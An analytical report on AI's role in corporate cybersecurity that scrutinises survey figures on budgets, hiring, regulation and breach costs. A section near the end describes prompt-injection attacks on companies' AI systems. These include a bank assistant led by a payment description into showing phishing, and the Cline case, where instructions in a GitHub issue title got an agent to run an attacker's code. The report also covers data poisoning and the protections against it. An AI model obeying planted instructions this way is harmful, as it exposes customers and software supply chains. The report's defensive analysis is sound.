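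Fake-account detection has an advantage over deepfake detection because the system can compare many accounts by their sign-up details, internet addresses, devices and timing of activity. Fifty new accounts from one device, all messaging strangers within minutes, look suspicious even if each profile is convincing. The system can then block an account, ask for more proof of identity or pass the case to a person. But families who share a computer can trigger the same warning, and a careful fraudster may avoid it by spreading accounts over many devices.

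AI-written profiles weaken any check that relies on clumsy or repeated text, so links between accounts probably matter more than before for detecting fakes. There is little public evidence on how well this detection works, partly because a platform can count the fake accounts it removes but not those it misses. Detection is also useless when the platform runs the fake accounts itself, as the Chinese dating-app studio did.

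### Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

An automated repair system searches source code for a flaw and tries to produce an input that triggers it, such as one that crashes the program. It then finds the faulty lines, writes a patch, rebuilds the program and runs the same input again. If the program no longer crashes and passes its other tests, the system offers the patch to the software's maintainers. They still need to review it, because a patch can stop the crash without fixing its cause, or break something that no test covers.

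The best public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that worked without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software, so they knew which ones the systems missed. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

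Those totals combine seven systems, so a company using only one should expect less. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. But the results show that even before the much stronger models of 2026, machines could do the whole job, from finding a flaw to testing a repair.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Its researchers checked every patch before submitting it, so human review still limited how fast the agent could work.

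Finding flaws has since become much faster than repairing them, as shown by the backlog of unfixed flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. Patches also protect a company only after it installs them, and it may first have to test them against old software and choose a time to restart important machines. BCG's May 2026 newsletter, *Cybersecurity at the Speed of AI*, discusses this kind of problem under the heading "The Limits of Tech Solutions".

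Companies seem to be using AI more for detection than for repair. Among breached organisations surveyed for IBM (2026), more than half used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls vulnerability management the task best suited to agents.

### Do funded programmes explain 89% against 71%?

Trials measure particular tasks, but BCG's December 2026 survey seems to show a benefit for whole organisations. EconoTimes reports that 89% of organisations with funded programmes against AI-powered attacks said they detected intrusions before harm occurred, compared with 71% of the others. BCG says this association does not prove that the programmes caused the difference.

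The 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 1,000 leaders answered, about 160 had funded programmes and 840 did not. For random samples of those sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points.

A more serious problem is that an organisation that funds a special programme probably also has experienced staff, good records and practised emergency plans, all of which help it catch intruders early. EconoTimes gives some evidence of this, reporting that 94% of the organisations with funded programmes kept an inventory of their AI systems, compared with 75% of those in BCG's middle tier.

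A simple example shows how maturity alone could produce BCG's result. Suppose that 95% of mature organisations detect intrusions early and 65% of the others do, whether or not they have a funded programme. Suppose also that 80% of the organisations with programmes are mature, but only 20% of those without:

- with programmes: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%;
- without programmes: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%.

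The programmes do nothing in this example, yet the survey result is the same.

Company size could have a similar effect, depending on how leaders understood the question. Large companies face more attacks, so they would have had more chances to say yes if the question was taken to mean catching at least one intrusion early. If every company had a 50% chance of catching each intrusion early, 75% of companies with two intrusions would catch at least one, as would 88% of companies with three. Those figures are close to BCG's, even though all the companies in this example are equally good at detection.

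The answers are also self-reported. A company cannot report an intrusion it never noticed, and a leader who argued for a budget has a reason to believe the money was well spent. But a company with a better programme may discover more of its failures, which would make the programme look less effective.

BCG could separate these explanations by comparing companies of similar size and maturity, or by following the same companies before and after they started a programme. Random assignment would be better. A firm with many subsidiaries could first give the programme to a randomly chosen half of them, then have outsiders stage the same test attacks on all of them.

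### IBM's $1.93 million

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found that breaches cost an average of $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that used none. The overall average cost of a breach was $4.99 million.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. The study covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to TechTargetジャパン's *データ侵害コストが過去最高に AI防御は“悪用の脅威”を超えられるか？* (2026), Ponemon interviewed 3,558 security staff and executives in 16 countries and regions.

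IBM, which sells security software, describes the difference as an effect of using AI and automation. In an article about the findings, IBM (2026) writes that they are "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach". The press release says companies that used the tools saved almost $2 million, but doesn't mention that this compares extensive use with none.

That omission matters because many organisations fall between extensive AI use and none. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that in IBM's 2025 edition, 29% of organisations used AI extensively for detection, 44% to a limited extent and 27% not at all. A company that already uses some AI therefore cannot expect to save $1.93 million by using more. The figure also combines AI with ordinary automation, such as a script that locks an account after too many failed logins.

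AI could plausibly save organisations money by shortening breaches. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that extensive users of AI identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than non-users, and an intruder with less time can usually steal less. But those users may also have better backups and clearer emergency plans, which would shorten a breach even without AI.

Company size probably has the opposite effect on the comparison. Large companies can afford more AI, but their breaches also tend to cost more because they hold more customer data. If IBM did not adjust for size, the comparison may understate the savings from AI.

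Studying only organisations that know they had a breach can also bias the estimate of how much AI saves. For example, two groups of ten companies, one with AI and one without, might each suffer five $6 million breaches and five $2 million breaches, one per company. If the companies with AI notice all ten, their average is $4 million. If the companies without AI notice only the five larger ones, their average in the study is $6 million. AI would appear to save $2 million per breach, although it did not reduce the cost of any. If AI instead stopped small breaches altogether, only large ones from the AI group would enter the study, and AI would look less useful than it was.

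The costs are partly estimates. IBM says that 63% of them came from lost business and from detection and escalation. A company can count the hours its staff and consultants spent on an investigation, but to estimate lost business it has to guess which customers would have stayed without the breach.

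## Why have companies been slow to respond?

BCG blames the slow response on flat budgets, scarce talent, scattered leadership, immature products and unclear regulation. Its article gives survey figures for only two of these: 5% of companies have raised cybersecurity spending significantly because of AI, and nearly 70% (69% in the press release) struggle to hire people with AI-cybersecurity skills. Companies may also have responded faster than BCG suggests, since its 7% deployment figure probably leaves out many that use some AI in defence.

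Neither figure shows that money or hiring caused a delay. If hiring was the obstacle, companies that had deployed AI defences should report less trouble hiring than companies that had not. Neither the article nor the release compares the two groups, and the comparison would be imprecise because only about 35 companies had deployed such defences. For a group that small, the margin of error on 69% is about 15 points.

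### What counts as a significant increase?

Neither BCG's article nor its release defines "significantly", but two articles about the Middle Eastern version give numbers. Arabian Reseller describes a rise of 25% to 75% over the past year as moderate and a rise of more than 75% as significant. Al Bayan's *70% من شركات الشرق الأوسط تتجه نحو الذكاء الاصطناعي لتعزيز دفاعاتها السيبرانية* (2026) gives the same numbers without the labels. Both articles probably draw on the same BCG text, so the second adds little confirmation.

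The African results are better evidence that the global survey used these bands. According to Arabian Reseller, 3% of African companies raised their budgets by more than 75%, and Okonji had reported in January that 3% had raised them significantly. Both figures almost certainly refer to the same survey answer.

| Rise in a $10 million budget | New budget | Category in the Middle Eastern version |
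|---|---|---|
| 12% | $11.2 million | Below moderate |
| 25% | $12.5 million | Moderate |
| 60% | $16 million | Moderate |
| 80% | $18 million | Significant |

A company that raised its spending by 60% would therefore not be counted in the 5%. One that doubled its budget might not be either, because BCG counted only increases "due to AI", and the company might have needed the money after buying a competitor. A budget growing 12% a year takes about five years to rise by 75%, so few companies could be expected to raise theirs that much in a single year.

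Other firms set a much lower bar. KPMG's *Is a Cybersecurity Boom on the Horizon?* (2025) calls planned increases of 6% to 10% "significant".

BCG's statement that "Budgets are flat" doesn't follow from the 5% figure it introduces. In the Middle East, no company reported a significant increase, but 56% reported a moderate one, and a 25% rise is not flat in the usual sense.

### How fast are budgets growing?

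| Source | Respondents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, December 2025 | 500 senior leaders | Significant increase because of AI | 5% |
| KPMG, autumn 2025 | 310 security leaders at large US organisations | Any increase in the past 12 months | 98% |
| IANS, 2025 | 587 CISOs, 88% of them in the US | Any increase | 47% |
| IANS, 2026 | 500 US security executives | Any increase | 45% |
| BCG, March 2026 | 302 CISOs | Growth in spending in 2025 | 12% |
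| EconoTimes, on BCG's December 2026 survey | 1,000 senior leaders | Any increase in the past year | 82% |

BCG's later research contradicts the claim that budgets are flat. In August 2026, BCG reported that spending had grown 12% in 2025, well above the 7% that CISOs had expected. BCG (2025) had predicted growth of about 10% for that year, so the increase may have been less surprising than that gap suggests. EconoTimes reports that 82% of the leaders in the December 2026 survey had larger budgets than a year before.

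The research firm IANS found much slower growth. Its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) reports that budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025, down from 8% the year before, and that 39% of CISOs had no change. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) gives average growth of 5% for 2026 and median growth of zero. A minority of companies with large increases pulled up the average. If one ignores the 10% that made cuts, the 45% with growing budgets must have raised them by about 11% on average, close to BCG's 12%.

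KPMG's and IANS's findings differ sharply, though they cover the same year and mostly the same country. KPMG surveyed only organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, but size alone cannot explain the gap. About 54% of the companies in the IANS sample had revenue above $1 billion. If 98% of those had raised their budgets, they alone would make up 53% of the sample, yet IANS found that only 47% of companies of all sizes had done so. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of companies, or their respondents understood the question differently.

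The Middle Eastern figure also looks high compared with the others. If 56% of companies raised budgets by at least 25% and none of the rest made cuts, the average increase was at least 14%. That is possible for one region, but leaders outside the security department may have been guessing.

Company finances seem to affect security budgets more than attacks do. Hinton reports that 78% of CISOs whose budgets shrank cited companywide cost-cutting. Only 3% of those with growing budgets cited a major breach in their industry, though 48% cited greater business or operational risk. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 71% of companies backed by venture capital raised security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones.

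So budgets really were flat at many American companies, but the 5% is poor evidence of it.

### Growing budgets can still be too small

BCG points out that CISOs must now secure AI models and agents as well as networks, data and user accounts, and that established vendors want customers to pay more for AI features. If a $10 million budget grows 12% but existing software and salaries cost 7% more, those higher costs take $700,000 of the extra $1.2 million, leaving $500,000 to cover all new tools and AI systems.

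Technology budgets have also grown faster than security budgets. IANS found that security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9% in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025, the first drop in five years. IANS attributes this partly to investment in AI and cloud computing, which gives security teams more systems to defend.

Retailers and hotels seem to be an exception. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* covers a survey by RH-ISAC, a group of retail and hospitality companies that share information about threats. Security spending at the companies surveyed rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025. But IANS listed retail and hospitality among the industries with the slowest budget growth that year, so the two samples probably differ a lot.

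The best argument for much larger increases is based on expected losses. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a breach that costs $5 million, roughly the average cost in IBM's study. Its expected loss is $250,000 a year, so a control that halves the chance of a breach is worth up to $125,000 a year. If AI doubles the chance of a breach to 10%, the same control is worth up to $250,000 a year. The company could then reasonably double its spending on that control, and a 12% increase would be far too small.

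This argument is weakest in assuming that AI has doubled the risk, because few companies can measure how much their own risk has changed. A control may also stop fewer attacks once attackers use AI, which would make it worth less than calculated. Some companies might gain more from using security features they already have, or from fixing badly configured systems, than from a bigger budget.

Few CISOs expect the increases in security spending to last. In BCG's March 2026 survey, 49% thought AI adoption would raise spending for one or two years before growth returned to normal, while 15% expected a sustained acceleration.

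### Are skilled people scarce, or too expensive?

BCG's 69% is the share of companies that find hiring difficult. There may be too few qualified people, or companies may offer too little to attract them. If they offer too little, that is a budget problem, and BCG would be counting part of the same obstacle twice.

IANS asked CISOs whether they had enough staff for their security plans, and only 11% said yes. Another 37% said they were stretched thin, and 53% said they were somewhat or significantly understaffed. Understaffing was most common in small teams, affecting 72% of those with fewer than ten people, compared with 19% of those with at least 100.

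CISOs blamed the staff shortage mainly on hiring and budget constraints. Steve Martano of Artico Search says in the report that CISOs have money for tools but not for more staff, so teams lack the people to use those tools fully. Muncaster reports 2026 figures that fit this account, with software rising from 29% to 35% of security budgets in a year, only two points behind staff and pay. In 2025, though, the average team grew by 7%, faster than the average budget.

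IANS says that no outside party pays for or influences its research, but Artico recruits security executives and benefits when companies hire more of them. Other surveys reached similar conclusions, however. *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), from the IT professional association ISACA, describes the same combination of overworked teams and falling budgets in Europe. In KPMG's survey, 53% of leaders called a lack of qualified candidates a serious challenge. About half were offering higher pay, and about half were providing more internal training.

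The 69% concerns people who know both AI and security, so none of these figures is directly comparable with it. One would expect it to be higher, because that combination is rarer. PwC's *AI is now the leading cybersecurity investment priority* (2025) also lists a lack of knowledge about applying AI to cybersecurity among companies' skills problems.

The shortage of specialists is therefore probably real, but it need not stop a company from using AI in defence. Switching on an AI feature in an email filter takes much less expertise than building AI agents. A company can also pay an outside provider, and more than half of the CISOs in BCG's March 2026 survey planned to spend more on managed security services. Outsourcing raises the question of who is responsible when an AI system fails, and ISG (2026), a technology research firm, found that customers increasingly wanted these providers to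 help settle it.

### Waiting for better products

BCG says that many AI security products are at an early stage, and that companies fear that their suppliers won't survive or that a long contract will tie them to a tool that soon becomes obsolete. BCG's August 2026 slideshow provides some support for this, reporting that 44% were waiting for stronger AI governance and clearer value from vendors before going further.

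Vendors' marketing makes it harder for companies to choose security products. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports that IANS researchers see vendors rushing to add AI features to profit from the hype. Jones also says about seven in ten CISOs made AI their top priority for new spending, but Hinton explains that respondents could choose several priorities, so many CISOs may have put something else first even though AI was the most popular choice.

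Waiting can be sensible when products improve quickly. A company that signs a three-year, $300,000 contract for a tool and replaces it after one year has wasted $200,000. But a company that waits goes without the tool's protection while attacks continue. A short contract or a trial on one part of the network reduces the possible waste and lets the company start without waiting for a perfect product.

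### One vendor or several?

BCG recommends a "diverse multi-vendor architecture" to deal with uncertain products, although most CISOs have been consolidating their vendors. According to BCG, mature organisations consolidate mostly to reduce complexity, and less mature ones to save money.

Using several vendors can help because their products may fail in different ways. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. In practice, similar products often miss the same attacks. If the second detector catches only half of what the first one misses, 5% get through, so the gain is smaller but worthwhile.

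Using several vendors also limits the damage when one fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies that used its software on every machine had to repair them all, while those with another vendor's software on some machines could keep part of the business running.

Consolidation also has advantages. A single system can connect a suspicious email, a login from a new country and a large download, which three separate products might each rate as minor. Fewer products mean fewer contracts to manage and fewer connections to maintain. In the earlier example of a million events a day, adding a second detector with the same 0.1% false-positive rate would raise the number of false alarms from 1,000 to up to 2,000, and most security teams are already short of staff.

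For a team of fewer than ten people, consolidation is probably the better choice, because alerts don't help if nobody reads them. A large bank has more reason to pay for a second supplier where one failure could stop the business. Both can prepare to switch by keeping contracts short and making sure they can export their data. BCG's advice makes most sense as a warning against depending completely on one company.

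### Which rules do companies face?

BCG says that most regulators have issued or drafted rules on AI and cybersecurity, but that most organisations don't know how to implement them. It calls this "regulatory uncertainty", though not knowing how to follow a published rule is partly a shortage of expertise.

By late 2026, companies in the European Union and the United States faced several sets of rules:

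| Rules | Who must follow them | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Manage cyber risk; give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | National laws were due in October 2024, but many countries were late |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Test systems, report major incidents and manage technology suppliers | Since January 2025 |
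| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected products | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rules (US) | Listed companies | Disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | Since December 2023 |
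| New York financial regulation (US) | Financial firms licensed in the state | Maintain a security programme and report incidents within 72 hours | Last amendments took effect in November 2025 |

American companies have no single federal cybersecurity law to follow. They face rules for particular industries, such as healthcare, and state laws on notifying people whose data has been stolen.

None of the rules in the table requires or forbids companies to buy AI defences. The preamble to NIS2 encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator published guidance on AI threats, including deepfakes, but said the guidance added no new requirements. A company that already meets the general rules therefore has little reason to wait for AI-specific ones before using an AI tool against phishing.

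Some of the uncertainty is real. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must protect them against attacks such as data poisoning. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months for many systems. Companies answering surveys around that time could not know which date to plan for. Software that analyses employees' behaviour processes personal data, so a European company has to check it against privacy law before using it.

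Unclear regulation looks like the weakest of BCG's five explanations for why companies aren't using AI in defence. Regulation can speed up spending as well as delay it, and BCG's slideshow attributes part of the growth in security budgets to "growing compliance requirements". Worry about regulation also seems to be declining. In a survey on AI in general, 39% of respondents named regulatory or compliance challenges among their top three concerns, down five points from the year before (BCG, 2026).

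### Would a board mandate help?

BCG says many executives treat AI as a matter for the IT department, but its article gives no figure for this. The 53% of executives who rank AI cyber threats among their organisation's top three risks clearly know about the problem, but they may still leave it to IT.

Other surveys describe more involved leaders. Deloitte's *The Global Future of Cyber Survey, 5th Edition*, which drew on more than 1,000 cyber and business leaders, says executive support and funding have helped companies defend themselves. Geller reports that in KPMG's survey of September 2026, many organisations had made the executive committee or a senior executive, in some cases the chief executive, responsible for AI. Much of this evidence is more recent than BCG's survey, so leadership may have improved since.

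A mandate from the board could help because security changes often need work from departments that don't report to the CISO, and a board can settle disputes between them. It can also protect the security budget from competing priorities, which 52% of leaders in KPMG's survey named as an obstacle to more funding. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, writes in the firm's May 2026 newsletter that one team's urgent task often loses priority when it passes to another team. BCG recommends that the CISO set policy centrally and hold the other teams to it.

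Many companies already have something like a mandate by law. NIS2 and DORA make management responsible for approving and overseeing cybersecurity measures, and American listed companies must describe their board's oversight every year. For these companies, BCG's advice adds little unless the board also provides money or sets targets. It matters more for private companies outside regulated industries.

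There is less evidence that mandates improve security. *AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, 2026) reports on research that found leadership more important than controls for AI security, but the two are hard to separate because good leaders tend to approve good controls. BCG's article does not compare companies with and without a mandate.

A mandate can also become a formality if the board approves a policy once a year and nobody follows it. BCG reduces that risk in the Middle Eastern version of its report by asking for named owners and measurable targets. The time needed to contain an intrusion would be a better target than the number of AI tools installed, and in separate advice to chief executives BCG calls containing major attacks and staying resilient "of paramount importance".

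### Deciding and installing

In BCG's December 2026 survey, 42% of organisations needed at least three months to agree that a new security control was necessary, and 71% needed at least that long to put it into operation, according to EconoTimes.

At least 13% of the organisations in the sample must be slow at both, since 42% and 71% add up to 113%, and at most 42% can be. If these organisations start installing a control only after agreeing on it, they need at least six months in total.

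Most organisations (58%) could agree on a control within a quarter, but only 29% could get one running in that time. This suggests that persuading executives is often easier than installing the control. Staff shortages and poor handovers between teams could both slow installation, and a board mandate would fix neither unless it came with more staff and clear responsibilities.

Some of this time is needed for testing, because a control that blocks suspicious logins can also lock out doctors or factory workers. Three months may be reasonable for replacing a multinational's login system, but it is far too long for adding a rule that staff must call back before changing a supplier's bank details. EconoTimes does not separate large projects from small ones, so the 71% may include many organisations that were slow for good reason.

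Companies could shorten the wait by deciding in advance which kinds of control need full approval. The CISO could then introduce small, reversible changes within days, while the board focused on the expensive ones. BCG's newsletter recommends something similar, with clear owners, agreed service levels and escalation rules, and advises companies to redesign these processes before automating them.

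## Are companies' own AI systems being attacked?

In 2025 BCG advised companies to secure the AI systems they were building, since attackers could target those too. Investigators and victims have since described attacks on companies' AI tools, and several surveys now cover them. But the surveys also count incidents that weren't attacks, such as an employee uploading customer data to a chatbot, and headlines tend not to distinguish between the two.

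### Why AI systems are easy to misuse

Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. An accounting program reads the amount on an invoice but won't carry out a command written there. A language model receives its instructions and data together, as one continuous text, and doesn't distinguish between them, according to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026). This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker tries to give a model instructions by getting text in front of it. The attacker may type the text into a chatbot, or hide it in an email or web page that the system will later read for someone else.

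The harm from an attack depends on what the system can access. A chatbot that only summarises public web pages can give a false summary. An assistant that can open customer accounts can reveal their contents, and an AI agent that can run commands can do damage by itself.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a simple test of this kind. Their security company, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank bunq, with instructions to the bank's AI assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description too. The attack could make the assistant show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. No criminal was involved, and Blue41 sells protection for AI agents, but the test shows that an attacker could do this just by sending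 a customer a small payment.

Data poisoning can work without giving the system any instructions. An attacker might change a supplier's bank details in a file that an assistant consults, and the assistant would then give the wrong account number while otherwise working normally. Companies may find this harder to notice than prompt injection because the system fails only on certain questions. The two attacks can overlap, since an attacker can plant instructions in a company's reference documents.

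Shadow AI can expose data without an attacker. A programmer who pastes code into a personal chatbot account to find a bug has copied it to a firm that may have no contract with the employer. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) gives figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches:

- 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, with or without approval;
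- 67% of users reached AI services there through accounts that did not belong to the company;
- shadow AI was the third most common harmful action by insiders who meant no harm, and its share had risen fourfold in a year;
- source code was the type of data that employees most often submitted.

Most of these leaks probably hurt nobody, because the data stays with the AI provider. But the employer cannot check that or have the data deleted.

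### How a bug report led to a tampered release

One of the best-documented attacks happened to Cline, a company whose AI coding agent programmers install on their own computers. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort the problem reports that people filed on GitHub, the website where it keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine where it read them. An attacker could take advantage of this in four steps:

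1. File a report whose title contains instructions to Claude.
2. Have Claude run the attacker's program. The machine had few permissions, so the program could not change Cline's code directly.
3. Flood a store of temporary files that this machine shared with others, until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and put tampered ones in their place.
4. Wait for the nightly process that prepared new versions of Cline to load the tampered files. That process had access to the keys for publishing the software.

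Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the system within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public library from which programmers install software, and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The thief probably got the key by the route above, though Cline says only that an attacker could have taken those steps.

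Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Programmers still downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline calls the addition benign, but Likhith calls the script that installed it malicious. Nothing else in the package had changed. Still, a company whose programmers installed the package now had an AI agent that nobody had approved, and the thief could have added something much worse.

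Prompt injection provided only the initial access, and the rest depended on ordinary failures: the shared files, a warning that nobody answered for 39 days, and a mistake with a key.

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes further cases. In one, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software provider. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had tampered with, and malware then spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole source code. Mandiant also found a criminal group using prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners in real attacks. These cases all involve software development, where AI often has permission to run commands, so they are weaker evidence about the risk to a retailer with a customer-service chatbot.

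### Attacks and mistakes in BCG's 2026 survey

EconoTimes reports three results from BCG's December 2026 survey that bear on how often such things happen:

| Result | Share | Was there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Encountered manipulation of their own AI systems, including prompt injection or poisoning | 21% | Yes |
| Reported exposure of sensitive data through their own AI tools or data pipelines | 32% | Sometimes; an employee's mistake can also do it |
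| Found employees using unapproved AI tools | 88% | No, and often no data leaked either |

Only the 21% figure directly supports the title of BCG's announcement, *Attackers Have Found a New Target*. Some companies probably reported both of the first two problems, so we can't add those figures to get 53%. The share with at least one of them is between 32% and 53%.

A data breach in Singapore at the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang shows how easily a mistake can sound like an attack. Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, attributes the breach to AI-generated code that the company deployed without adequate testing. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, traces the fault to a bad prompt and reports that the company sent its marketing emails in batches of 1,000 customers. Recipients could presumably see the other addresses in their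 batch. Nobody broke in, and defences against prompt injection would not have helped.

The 21% should be more reliable than BCG's 60% for AI-enabled attacks, because a company can examine the records of its own systems. It could still be too low, since many companies don't keep such records. It could also overstate the harm, because EconoTimes does not separate attempts from successes. The figure might even include a customer who, out of curiosity, told a support chatbot to ignore its instructions.

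The 88% partly measures how hard companies looked, because a company that never checks for unapproved tools won't find any. It has nothing to do with the 88% that planned to deploy AI defences in 2025. EconoTimes mentions yet another 88%, from the security company Check Point, which is the share of organisations regularly using generative AI that had at least one prompt with a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Check Point found such a risk in one prompt in 36. If that rate applied everywhere, an organisation would need to send only 75 prompts to have an 88% chance of at least one:

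1 − (35/36)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.88

That makes the figure nearly inevitable for any company that uses AI a lot, and it counts risky prompts, not confirmed leaks. BCG's March 2026 survey of CISOs comes closer to counting leaks. It found that the average company had 25 sensitive-data incidents in a year, though a few companies with hundreds of incidents could have raised that average.

In its study of data breaches, IBM found that roughly one organisation in five had suffered an attack on its AI models or applications, which is close to BCG's 21%. But every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so its figure doesn't confirm BCG's estimate for companies in general.

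Shadow AI seems to have been the more common problem. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, incidents involving it rose from 20% in IBM's 2025 edition to 43%, at an average cost of $5.39 million. IBM's figure for prompt injection, one of the two most expensive kinds of attack on AI, is not much higher at $5.89 million. Some shadow AI incidents may also have involved attackers, for instance if they broke into a tool the company didn't know it had.

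### PwC asked about readiness

Between May and July 2026, PwC asked business and technology leaders a different question, about their biggest gaps in preparedness. In its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems, ahead of cloud threats (40%), breaches at suppliers (34%) and ransomware (33%). Markovic explains that "biggest" here means among their top five.

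PwC's 50% and BCG's 21% don't conflict, because a leader can feel unprepared for something the company has never experienced. Ransomware probably ranks lower because companies have had years to prepare for it, not because it does less damage.

Press coverage made PwC's result sound stronger. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, writes that 52% said adversarial AI attacks were the biggest gap. That figure comes from a separate PwC question about which AI-enabled attacks leaders were least prepared for, and data poisoning also scored 52%. Markovic defines adversarial attacks as subtle changes to an AI system's input that make it give wrong answers. PwC's label "AI-enabled" is confusing, because attackers don't need AI to carry out either adversarial attacks or data poisoning.

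In BCG's December survey, 42% of leaders said their top priority was using AI to strengthen their defences, and 29% said it was protecting the AI they use or build, according to EconoTimes. The two priorities may overlap, because an AI agent in the security team also reads text that attackers wrote. In PwC's survey, where respondents could apparently name several factors behind their spending plans, 45% included securing AI and autonomous agents.

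It is often unclear who should do this work. In a PwC survey of chief executives and security and risk leaders, 29% said the technology function was accountable for AI governance and risk, 26% named a dedicated AI leader or team, and only 17% named the CISO or security function.

### The main protections

A company first needs an inventory of its AI systems that records who runs each one and what data it can reach. The inventory should cover the systems "the organization is building," which BCG mentions in its 2025 recommendation, as well as products the company has bought and tools its staff have adopted.

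Limiting a model's permissions is probably the most dependable protection, because it works even if an attacker deceives the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the security training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, regard written instructions to a model as suggestions. They recommend a "default-deny" rule, under which a system can do only what someone has expressly allowed. At Cline, Claude could presumably have sorted problem reports without being able to run commands.

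Logging records what a system read and did, so investigators can trace an attack afterwards. Guardrails check a system's input or its actions as it works, for example by looking for planted instructions or requiring a person to approve a large payment. A guardrail that is itself a language model can have the same weakness as the system it protects, as the attacks on AI security scanners showed. PwC advises that when an outcome has to be right every time, an agent's output should pass through a control the agent cannot influence.

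Finally, a company needs a way to stop a running system, which includes cancelling its passwords and keys. Cline switched off the vulnerable system in half an hour, but a key it had failed to cancel still worked eight days later.

OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports that only four in ten organisations in IBM's study limited access to their AI systems.

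| Protection | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | 94% with a funded programme against AI-powered attacks; 75% of mid-tier organisations | EconoTimes, on BCG's December 2026 survey |
| Limited access to AI systems | About 40% | OODA Loop, on IBM's 2026 study |
| Monitoring and logging of AI agents | 23% in use, 37% piloting | BCG, March 2026 |
| Guardrails for agents' actions | 17% in use, 34% piloting | BCG, March 2026 |
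| Detection of prompt injection | 16% in use, 27% piloting | BCG, March 2026 |
| Way to stop a running AI system | 57% with a funded programme; 27% of mid-tier organisations | EconoTimes, on BCG's December 2026 survey |

The March percentages are rough because only 70 people answered, which puts the margin of error on the 23% at about 10 points. In the December results, 57% of organisations with funded programmes could stop a running AI system, compared with 27% of mid-tier organisations. Only 16% had funded programmes, so if the rest were no better equipped than the mid-tier, at most 32% of the sample could stop one (0.16 × 57% + 0.84 × 27%). Many more had a list of their AI systems.

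IBM's study offers some evidence that limiting access helps. Of the 602 organisations in the study, about 120 had their AI attacked, and 92% of those (some 110) lacked proper access controls. About 60% of the whole sample did not limit access. If both percentages describe the same controls, attacks hit about 10 of the 240 organisations that limited access (4%) and 110 of the 360 that didn't (roughly 30%).

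The difference is too big to be due to luck, but hindsight might explain some of it. An organisation that has just suffered an attack on its AI is likely to conclude that its access controls weren't proper, whatever it thought of them before.

### Does BCG's chart show that controls reduce harm?

In August 2026 BCG made a broader claim, that AI security controls are "well-correlated to better cybersecurity". CISOs with more of them were "far less likely" to report significant impact from three kinds of threat. The evidence is a chart in BCG's slideshow that compares 18 respondents who had at least seven active controls with 26 who had three or fewer:

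| Threat with significant impact | Seven or more controls | Three or fewer | Difference | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerability exploitation | 24% | 46% | 22 points | 28 points |
| Data leakage to AI tools | 29% | 36% | 7 points | 28 points |
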